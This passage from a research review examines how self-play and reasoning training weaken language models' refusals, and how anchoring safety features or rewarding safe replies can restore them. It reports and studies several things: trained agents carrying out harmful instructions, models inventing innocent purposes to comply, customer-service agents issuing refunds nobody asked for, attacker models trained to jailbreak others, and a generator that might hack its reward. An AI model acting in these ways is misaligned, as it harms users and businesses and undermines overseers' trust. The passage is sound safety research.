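A small refusal test can also suggest a loss of safety that didn't happen. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to existing mathematics problems. One refusal test seemed to show a 10-point fall, which they call a phantom because the test was too small to support it. They recommend calculating how large such a test must be before running it.

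Repeating a test on the same model can also change the result, even if the model always chooses the most likely next word, as it did in the three safe-rate tests. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice this way on 200 mathematics problems, 7.5% of the results changed between right and wrong. The same rate on HarmBench would change 30 verdicts. If the direction of each change were random, the safe rate would typically move by about 1.4 points, well below any of the four falls. Refusals may be more or less stable than mathematics answers, so this estimate is rough.

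Testing many requests also can't show how much the result depends on the training run. There is one released run for each model, plus the 200-step runs for the two smaller ones. The evidence for a decline in these Qwen models is good, but the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

### What "safe" means for a base model

Shao and colleagues describe the decline as an erosion of the models' "inherent safety alignment". That phrase is odd for base models, because they have had no separate training to refuse. The general 7B model's starting score of 64% counts useless and irrelevant replies as safe, so it isn't the share of requests the model refused.

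Self-play could therefore lower the safe rate just by making the model better at following instructions. A model that used to reply off-topic might now answer the question, with no change in its tendency to refuse. This could especially affect results on HEx-PHI, whose judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, because Shao and colleagues count every score below 5 as safe. A score of 4 means the reply contains prohibited content but doesn't fully deliver what the user wanted. If self-play turns such a reply into a complete answer, the safe rate falls even though the earlier reply was already harmful.

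The refusal counts on RedCode-Gen are harder to explain this way, because better coding skill alone shouldn't make a model stop refusing. The 7B coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and one afterwards, while the 14B model went from 52 refusals to 8. The refusals before self-play may have come from pretraining text, which can include conversations with chatbots.

Even this test has no score for a reply that neither refuses nor contains code. Its judge gives 0 for a clear refusal and 1 or more for a reply with code, depending on how well the code works. If the judge gave 0 to some replies that did neither, part of the original refusal rate was a failure to write code, which self-play could reduce because it trains a model to write code.

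The starting models give mixed evidence on whether ability alone makes replies less safe. If it did, the 14B models should have had lower safe rates than the 7B models before self-play training. This was true of the coder models on all three tests, but the general models showed the opposite pattern.

A better test would add harmless requests of the same kind and length, and count how often each model gives a complete answer. If complete answers to harmless and harmful requests increased by similar amounts, better instruction-following would be enough to explain the increase. Sorting the old and new replies into refusals, useless answers and useful ones would also help.

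The same problem affects the study's result for SEAgent, a computer-use agent that learns from increasingly difficult tasks written by a separate curriculum generator. After training, SEAgent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. But it had also become better at ordinary tasks. Its success rate in the code editor VS Code, for example, rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. It may therefore have completed more unsafe actions partly because it had become better at completing tasks in general.

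After training, SEAgent carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused. In one published example, the trained agent starts adding a horrific picture to a normal video to startle viewers. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites, which are fake pages designed to steal information. Unlike the Absolute Zero models, SEAgent started from a model that had already gone through preference training, so it began with more caution that further training could remove.

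### Harmless puzzles can still weaken refusals

One possible cause is that the proposer wrote harmful tasks and the solver learned to accept them. A LessWrong commenter had raised a similar concern. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from a self-play run and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly unsafe. They do not describe how they searched, but the result is plausible because the tasks are puzzles about short functions.

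To test whether the self-play loop itself was responsible, they then collected all the puzzles that the 7B coder model had solved correctly during self-play and used them for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given solutions. This version had no proposer and no reward.

| Version of the 7B coder model | HarmBench safe rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.5% |
| Self-play | 63.5% |
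| Supervised training on the same solutions | 52.25% |

Supervised training lowered the safe rate by 18.25 points and self-play lowered it by 7, a difference of 11.25 points, or about 3.2 standard errors. Shao and colleagues conclude that "optimization pressure" might be a primary root cause, meaning that training for one goal can overwrite behaviour that isn't part of that goal. The comparison more directly supports a narrower conclusion, that training on correct solutions to harmless puzzles is enough to lower the safe rate, even without a contest between proposer and solver.

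The experiment doesn't show that self-play generally harms safety less than supervised training does. The two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts, and the supervised version was run on only one model. Both methods used puzzles from the model, so the experiment can't show whether human-written puzzles would have been safer.

The team also tried to restore the general 7B model's safety with direct preference optimisation on 1,000 pairs of safety examples from an existing dataset. This raised its HarmBench safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. The improvement of 13 replies and the remaining gap of five are each less than one standard error, so the extra training could have restored safety completely or not at all. It also reintroduced outside data, which Absolute Zero was designed to avoid.

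### Larger losses in instruction-tuned models

Models that already refuse harmful requests make a clearer test. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained each of three small instruction-tuned models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, which compares groups of answers much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. They measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

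The models began by refusing 96–99% of the requests and ended at about 70–75% under both methods. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. The paper shows the Absolute Zero results only in charts, but gives exact figures for EVOL-RL:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

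These drops in refusal rates are far too large to come from the choice of requests. They are also hard to attribute to incompetence in the starting models, which were refusing nearly everything. But a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues write that a model refusing 70% of harmful requests will comply with nearly a third, although some of the replies that aren't refusals could be confused or useless. To support that claim, they would need to report how many of these replies were harmful.

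Three of the six percentages (69.85, 96.22 and 72.13) don't match any whole number of refusals out of 520. They could be averages over several tests, but the paper doesn't mention any. The paper also reports 69.85% for a different model, the larger Gemma-2-9B-IT. These discrepancies don't make a fall of about 25 points unlikely, but they are a reason to want a replication.

### Anchoring the features behind refusals

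Absolute Zero does not penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that covers only the parts of the model they associate with refusals.

To find these parts, they use transcoders, which are extra networks that describe the activity in each layer as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature gets a score for its contribution to a refusal:

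score = activation × change in log P(refusal) per unit of activation

If a feature has an activation of 2 and each extra unit would raise the log-probability of a refusal by 0.3, its score is 0.6. The team calculated these scores on 1,429 prompts from three datasets and kept the features that scored highly on all three. This "safety circuit" contains 1.2% to 1.8% of the features, depending on the model.

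Switching these features off in the Llama model lowered its refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The selected features clearly affect refusals, but about half of the refusals remained with those features switched off, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

During self-play, training maximises

self-play objective − λ · drift of the safety features

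where λ sets the price of drifting. The system measures drift by comparing the current features with the original ones on 64 sample prompts. All the other features can change freely.

With this penalty, refusals stayed above 95% in all three models and under both training methods, while benchmark scores improved about as much as without it. A more familiar remedy, rewarding the model for replies that a safety reward model approves of, preserved fewer refusals and reduced the benchmark gains. The team also ran two harder tests:

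| Test | Safety, no penalty | Safety, with penalty | Benchmarks, no penalty | Benchmarks, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The method may make models refuse harmless requests often enough for ordinary users to notice. Liu and colleagues say that it keeps these refusals below 18% on 1,000 harmless requests. They don't report the starting models' rate, so the increase is unknown.

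The paper also gives two values for λ in the main experiments, 0.1 in one passage and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because in the paper's test of different values, the refusal rate was only around 90% at λ = 0.5.

They prove that if the drift is at most ε, the refusal rate can change by at most C√ε. But they never calculate the constant C, so developers can't use the theorem to work out a numerical limit. The theorem also assumes that refusals depend mainly on the selected features, but half of the refusals remained when the team switched those features off.

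Two further experiments would make the results easier to judge. One would apply an ordinary drift penalty to the whole model, like the one in *Tulu 3*, to show whether finding the safety features is worth the extra work. The other would test the model on disguised requests or longer tasks. The method keeps the features that produce refusals to direct requests from changing, so it is most likely to pass a test made up of direct requests.

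### Would human-chosen problems do the same?

None of this shows that self-set tasks are the cause. To test this, researchers would have to train the same starting model by the same method on problems that people chose, then give both trained models the same safety tests. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

Liu and colleagues describe EVOL-RL as using self-generated problems, but the original paper's title describes learning "without labels", which could also mean learning from human-written questions with the answers removed. If so, the similar falls on safety tests under EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero would suggest that it matters little who writes the questions.

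*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) gives more direct evidence that ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals. Models from several families complied with harmful requests far more often after harmless training in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Most had learned by imitating worked reasoning, but one 14B Qwen3 model had trained only by reinforcement learning, on an existing set of mathematics problems. The test of that model comes closest to the missing comparison, although the model differs from the Absolute Zero models in starting point and training.

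The trained models could still recognise harmful requests, and labelled nearly all of them unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests. Many reasoning traces contained a statement that the request was dangerous, followed by an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to one model's training data restored most of its refusals without lowering its scores on the reasoning benchmarks.

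By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes, in the words of its title, that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards "Maintains Safety Guardrails". Both results could be right, because the effect may depend on the starting model, the length of training and whether there is a drift penalty. Shao and colleagues' own comparison also suggests that reinforcement learning may do less damage than imitation. Because the findings differ, nobody can assume that training on human-chosen problems would have lowered the Absolute Zero models' safety by the same amount.

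Refusal rates can fall without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a 480B Qwen3 coding model notes on strategies that had worked in earlier software tasks. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents became less safe when they reused experience from harmless tasks. This mechanism differs from self-play, but neither requires harmful training data.

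Researchers could run much of the missing comparison with existing models. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on human-curated problems, started from the same general Qwen2.5-7B as one of the Absolute Zero models. Researchers could send the SALAD-Bench requests to both models and their shared starting point to see whether the self-play model lost more safety. The test would be imperfect because the two systems also differ in subject and training method. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised training, but none of their five research questions concerned safety.

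### Self-play that rewards safe replies

The effect of self-play also depends on what it rewards. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, used it to make models safer. They started with three copies of a Qwen3 model: an attacker, which acts as the proposer, a defender, which acts as the solver, and an evaluator, which acts as the judge. The three copies take turns to train:

1. The attacker rewrites a harmful request in a form that the defender may fail to refuse. It earns more when the attack works on several different models, and less when it repeats earlier attacks. A separate judge checks that the request still means the same thing.
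2. The defender answers the new requests. It earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is safe and also helpful.
3. The evaluator learns to tell these three kinds of reply apart, using labels on which several other models have voted.

The difference between 0 and 1 matters because a defender that refused everything would never receive the highest reward. To receive it, the defender has to offer something useful, such as safe advice related to the request.

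Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14B defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests. Its reasoning scores barely changed. On AIME 2025, for example, it went from 71.67% to 71.56%. The 4B and 8B defenders also became safer, though their results fluctuated between rounds.

Self-play therefore doesn't always make models less safe. But this result doesn't show how to protect a model like Absolute Zero, because the defender trained only on safety requests and not on puzzles. Training a model on both at once would be a useful experiment.

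Tan and colleagues say their method needs almost no human annotation, but people still made important choices. The attacks began with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and nine ways of disguising them, with an example of each disguise. People also defined the three kinds of reply and chose the models that voted on the labels.

The evaluator's accuracy jumped between the 8B and 14B models, which the paper doesn't explain. By the end of training, it was right 56.2% of the time at 4B, 64.3% at 8B and 98.2% at 14B. The 14B evaluator was already right 97.0% of the time before training. The two smaller defenders improved even though their evaluators were often wrong, perhaps because the evaluators made fewer mistakes on the clearest cases. The team acknowledges that a closed loop could amplify evaluation errors.

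### Lost refusals and harmful aims

A model that stops refusing is more dangerous when a user wants to cause harm, which is a different problem from a model that has begun to pursue harm itself. If a user asks for a script to delete old backups, a model that has only lost its refusals will write it, while a model with a harmful aim might write one that also deletes the current backups and hides that it did so.

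HarmBench and similar tests can't distinguish between these two models, because the user always asks for something harmful. Both models would comply and get a low safe rate. To detect a harmful aim, researchers need to test models on harmless requests in many settings and have a way to find damage or deception that nobody asked for.

The limited evidence better fits the explanation that models become less likely to refuse. Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of one model and found that reasoning training had made it more inclined to comply. When its reasoning supplied an innocent purpose for a request, its internal signal for harmfulness also weakened. Strengthening that signal restored refusals. The model seems to have become too willing to help, but this finding comes from ordinary reasoning training and may not apply to self-play.

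SEAgent's "unsafe intention rate" is how often GPT-4o judged that the agent tried to take an unsafe action, either because the user had asked for it or because the agent had met a danger such as a phishing page. Despite its name, the rate mostly doesn't measure the agent's aims. An agent that clicks on a phishing link has failed to notice or avoid a danger, but it hasn't necessarily formed a plan to harm the user.

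Shao and colleagues came closer to testing unrequested behaviour when they gave customer-service agents records of earlier conversations. An agent asked only about the exchange policy might issue a refund, because refunds had earned high satisfaction scores. In one run across four fields, including medicine and finance, GPT-5 made inappropriate choices of this kind in 14 of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None of the models did so without the records.

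Nobody had asked for those refunds, but the prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score and listed how often each action had achieved it. The agents were pursuing their assigned goal in a way that hurt the company. These experiments also involved no self-play and did not change the models' weights.

None of these studies tested a self-play model for harmful aims. There is little reason to expect such aims from Absolute Zero's puzzles, which contain no victims and no reward for harming anyone. TriPlay-RL's attacker would be a better model to test, because its training rewards it for getting other models to produce harmful replies. The 14B attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from about 22% to 68%. Training a model to attack other models might cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. Tan and colleagues expect this training to make the attacker less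 safe, but they report no tests of how it treats ordinary users.

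## Self-play from random weights, without human text

A self-play model that writes something troubling may have learned it from human text. Every language model described so far, except Minimo, which worked only in formal mathematics, had learned from such text before self-play began. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik and colleagues started two small networks from random weights. The generator, which corresponds to the proposer, writes short programs. The learner, which corresponds to the solver, predicts their output one byte (a whole number from 0 to 255) at a time. Neither network trains on text, images or other natural data, but after training, the team measured how well the learner could predict such data.

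### Universal machines and Solomonoff induction

The programs run on a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of cells, a head that moves along it, and fixed rules for what to write and where to move next. A universal one takes a program as input and can compute anything that any other Turing machine can, given enough time and tape. An ordinary computer is universal apart from its limited memory.

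Cowsik and colleagues used a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight instructions. These move the head left or right, add or subtract one, begin or end a loop, print the current cell, or read a random byte. The program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds two, producing 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 255 before wrapping round to 1. The machine ignores unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions runs, and even an untrained generator can't write an invalid program.

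In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict sequences like these. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output matches the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. The team's version of the language has 19 symbols, so a program of n symbols can be given a weight of 19⁻ⁿ. A seven-symbol program that outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 9 would have 19² = 361 times the weight of a nine-symbol program that outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 4. If these were the only two candidates, the method would predict 9 with a probability of 361/362, or about 99.7%.

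No computer can do this in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print anything more. A network can learn a rough approximation by training on the output of many programs. Bloem (2025) did this with randomly generated computations in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* and found that it helped with later tasks. Cowsik and colleagues instead let the generator adapt its programs to what the learner can currently learn.

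### Rewarding what can be learned

The learner trains like an ordinary language model. Its loss on a sequence, in bits per byte, is

average of −log₂ P(next byte given the earlier bytes)

Treating all 256 values as equally likely gives a loss of 8, and perfect prediction gives 0.

The generator learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a program is

|(P ⊙ g) · (θ_past − θ_now)|

where g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights from halfway through the run so far. P rescales the gradient entry by entry. Without P, the product estimates how much the loss on that output has fallen since the halfway point. Three outputs with invented losses show the effect:

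| Output | Loss at the halfway point | Loss now | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The learner masters constant sequences early and then learns nothing more from them. It can't learn anything from random bytes, because the best prediction is always a probability of 1/256 for each value. A reward for high loss alone would favour random bytes, which the generator could produce by reading them in and printing them. The team's reward estimates learning more directly than the solve rate does, and it doesn't require the learner to make repeated attempts.

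The team tested the reward by changing it in a model with one million parameters. The table shows losses on data the model had not trained on (lower is better). In the "shuffled" version, each program received another program's reward.

| Data | Random programs, no generator | Shuffled rewards | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
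| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The full system did best on all the natural data in this table. Cowsik and colleagues emphasise how much worse the shuffled version was, but it still achieved about three-quarters of the full system's improvement over random programs on web text, and a little over a third on images. Shuffled rewards don't indicate which programs helped, so much of the improvement on text must have another cause. The system also replays old programs and makes small changes to some of them, which may help by itself. Training on uninformative rewards could also have strengthened useful tendencies in the generator, as it did in some Qwen models. Separating these explanations would require testing a version that keeps replay and mutation but leaves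 the generator untrained.

Removing the absolute value lowered the loss on web text to 5.06 but made most other results worse. Reversing the sign raised that loss to 10.62, which is worse than treating every byte as equally likely.

### How the losses fell with more compute

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could read about 4,000 bytes at a time. The test data included web pages, small colour photographs, one-second speech recordings, 40 classical pieces reduced to single melodies, human DNA, C source code and formal proofs, all converted to bytes. Across several of these datasets, the loss fell predictably as self-play used more compute. The team fitted the curve

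L(C) = A · C⁻ᵇ + E

where C is compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches, and b sets how quickly it gets there. The team compared its exponents with published ones for models trained directly on similar data.

| Data | b, self-play | b, trained on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
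| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

On web text, ten times the compute removes about 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 10% to 20% for the published models. Each curve has its own floor, and the self-play floor is higher, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that self-play predicts text better than ordinary training. The DNA figure is particularly hard to compare because the encoding uses only eight of the 256 byte values, and a learner can get from 8 bits per byte to 3 just by learning which values occur. A model built for DNA would normally have this restriction built in.

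To explain the curves, Cowsik and colleagues divide the information in natural data into two kinds. Contingent information is specific to one world, such as the name of a capital city. Universal structure, such as repetition or nesting, appears in data from many sources. They write the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the model's size, D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u is the amount of universal structure. In this formula, C is a constant, not compute. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the loss caused by missing facts remains. The researchers also stressed this limit in a university statement reported in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026).

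The team infers from the similar exponents that universal structure may account for an important part of what ordinary models gain from more data. That is possible, but the formula is weak evidence for it. The formula reproduces the observed curve because the team assumes that self-play generates universal structure at a power-law rate, and no experiment measured that rate separately.

A comparison with random grammars supports the narrower claim that self-play teaches patterns found in many kinds of data. The team trained another model on strings from these grammars, which have nested structure like that of language. That model did better than the self-play model on text and code but substantially worse on images, music and speech. The programs also became more useful as self-play continued, because new models predicted text, speech and images better when the team trained them on programs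 from longer stretches of self-play.

### A head start for ordinary training

The team also used the trained learner as the starting point for ordinary training. A 24.4-million-parameter model that began this way needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound to converge, compared with 496 million from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. These reductions of 35% and 28% don't count the compute used for self-play, which the team treats as needed only once. The difference in loss between the two starting points had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

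Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) saw a similar pattern in *PRECOCIAL*, using a different method. They had Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrite a program that generates practice data, and kept the versions that best prepared a tiny network for a chosen dataset. The advantage of data from these versions over other practice data was also largest early in the training that followed, and shrank as that training continued. The practice data contained no English words, but human text still influenced it through Claude and the samples of the target data in Claude's prompt.

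### Number sequences and rules learned from examples

Cowsik and colleagues searched the generator's programs for five kinds of number sequence: arithmetic, geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like (each number is the sum of the previous two). Of 164 million random programs they drew for comparison, 1,526 printed arithmetic sequences and none printed the other four kinds. At self-play's rate of 1,024 new programs a round, random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of those four. In the self-play runs, a geometric sequence had appeared by round 256 and the other three kinds by round 512.

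The arithmetic sequences are not evidence of learning, because one was already there in round 0. The other four kinds are much better evidence, even if pooling several self-play runs made early discoveries somewhat more likely. Human choices affected some details. The program that printed 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 used an instruction that multiplies by three, one of ten shortcuts the team had added to the language. Random sampling could use the same shortcuts, so they don't explain the difference between the methods. It is unclear whether practising on these sequences helped the learner predict natural data.

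The learner could also work out a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In one task, each example was a 0, two numbers and their sum. After 0, 12, 30, 42 and 0, 7, 9, 16, the learner might receive 0, 20, 5 and have to predict 25. At first it predicted common bytes, then it copied earlier ones. After about four examples, it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight it got the other four right too.

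With enough examples, the learner approached 100% accuracy on reversing a string, looking up values in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. It also improved at finding the largest or smallest number in a list. The model trained on grammars did well only at looking up values, and the one trained on random programs showed little in-context learning.

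### What such a model can do with language

The one-million-parameter model's loss of 5.34 on web text is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes. That is far fewer than the 256 possible bytes, but knowing only how often each byte occurs would do about as well. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) found that byte frequencies alone bring the loss to around 5 in Wikipedia samples from six languages. The larger self-play models predicted text better, but their 4,000-byte window holds only about 800 English words, which is very little text for working out a language.

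A model with a longer window can do much better. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion bytes from randomly generated artificial systems. The training used no human text or self-play, although people designed the rules for generating the systems. When the model was given Wikipedia text without further training, its loss fell from 8 to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, depending on the language. It still predicted text worse than modern language models do.

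The same model learned to count from examples. It also learned to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% of the time when they were close. These tasks all involve recognising patterns in symbols, and a model could learn that one word often follows another without connecting either to anything in the world. Both teams tested prediction and simple rules, and neither result shows that a model can understand a request or answer a question in words.

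### Choices people still made

Cowsik and colleagues removed human data from the networks' training, but they made many decisions that shape what the networks learn:

- Architecture. They chose the type of network, its size and how much it can read at once. These affect which patterns it learns most easily.
- The machine. In principle, a universal machine can run any program, but the choice of instructions determines which programs are short. The ten shortcuts came from patterns common in human-written Brainfuck.
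- Limits and variety. People set the time and memory limits, and sorted successful programs into up to 36 groups by length and depth of loops. Drawing equally from these groups helps to keep the programs varied.
- The reward. The team defined progress and supported its choice with tests on natural data, so such data can influence the design even though neither network trains on it.
- The evaluation. People decided which datasets to use and how to turn sounds, pictures and melodies into bytes. They also decided which number sequences counted as recognisable.

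### Could anyone test its aims?

The usual safety tests would not measure this model's values. Given a harmful request from HarmBench, the model would continue it with more bytes, almost certainly gibberish. A judge would presumably mark nearly every reply as harmless, so the safe rate would be close to 100% and the refusal rate close to zero. Tests of base models have the same problem in a less extreme form.

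The experiment also can't show what caused the Llama model's trace about outsmarting humans. A network that has never seen English can't write such a trace, whatever behavior its training rewards, so the absence of one is not evidence that self-play is harmless.

Starting from random weights makes simpler habits easier to trace. The learner had no earlier training, so its habits must come from its architecture, the training process or both. For example, it tends to copy earlier bytes when it hasn't yet worked out a rule, a disposition that has nothing to do with people. Copying was enough to answer 6% to 8% of questions about the largest or smallest number correctly before the learner had seen any examples.

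Researchers could also check whether the generator hacks its reward. Because the reward uses an absolute value, the generator can earn as much from sequences the learner has become worse at as from those it has become better at. In principle, it could stop producing one kind of sequence until the learner forgets it, then bring it back for an easy reward. Replaying old programs should make this harder. Counting how often each kind of sequence appears, disappears and returns would show whether it happens. Even if it did, the generator would only be exploiting a formula, which would be weak evidence of how a more capable system would treat people.

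To test for aims, researchers need a system that can choose between outcomes. The learner only predicts, and the generator's programs affect nothing beyond the training process. A later system could act in a simulated world where some actions damage another agent's work. It would have to be skilled enough to avoid the damage, since otherwise researchers couldn't tell a choice from a mistake. The tests would also have to give no extra reward for causing damage. If the system still chose to cause damage across many unfamiliar situations, researchers would have evidence of a harmful disposition without asking it anything in words.

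A model would have to learn language before researchers could test what it says about its values. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models on synthetic patterns first, then on a small, carefully chosen set of human texts that supply meaning. Those texts would again be a possible source of any troubling statement. To separate their influence from that of self-play, researchers could train two copies of a network on the same text, one starting from self-play weights and the other from random weights. A tendency in both copies would point to the text, while one that appeared only in the self-play copy, over several runs, would point to self-play. Researchers should compare the copies at a stage when both predict text equally well, because the self-play copy would probably learn faster and might otherwise seem different only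 because it had learned more.
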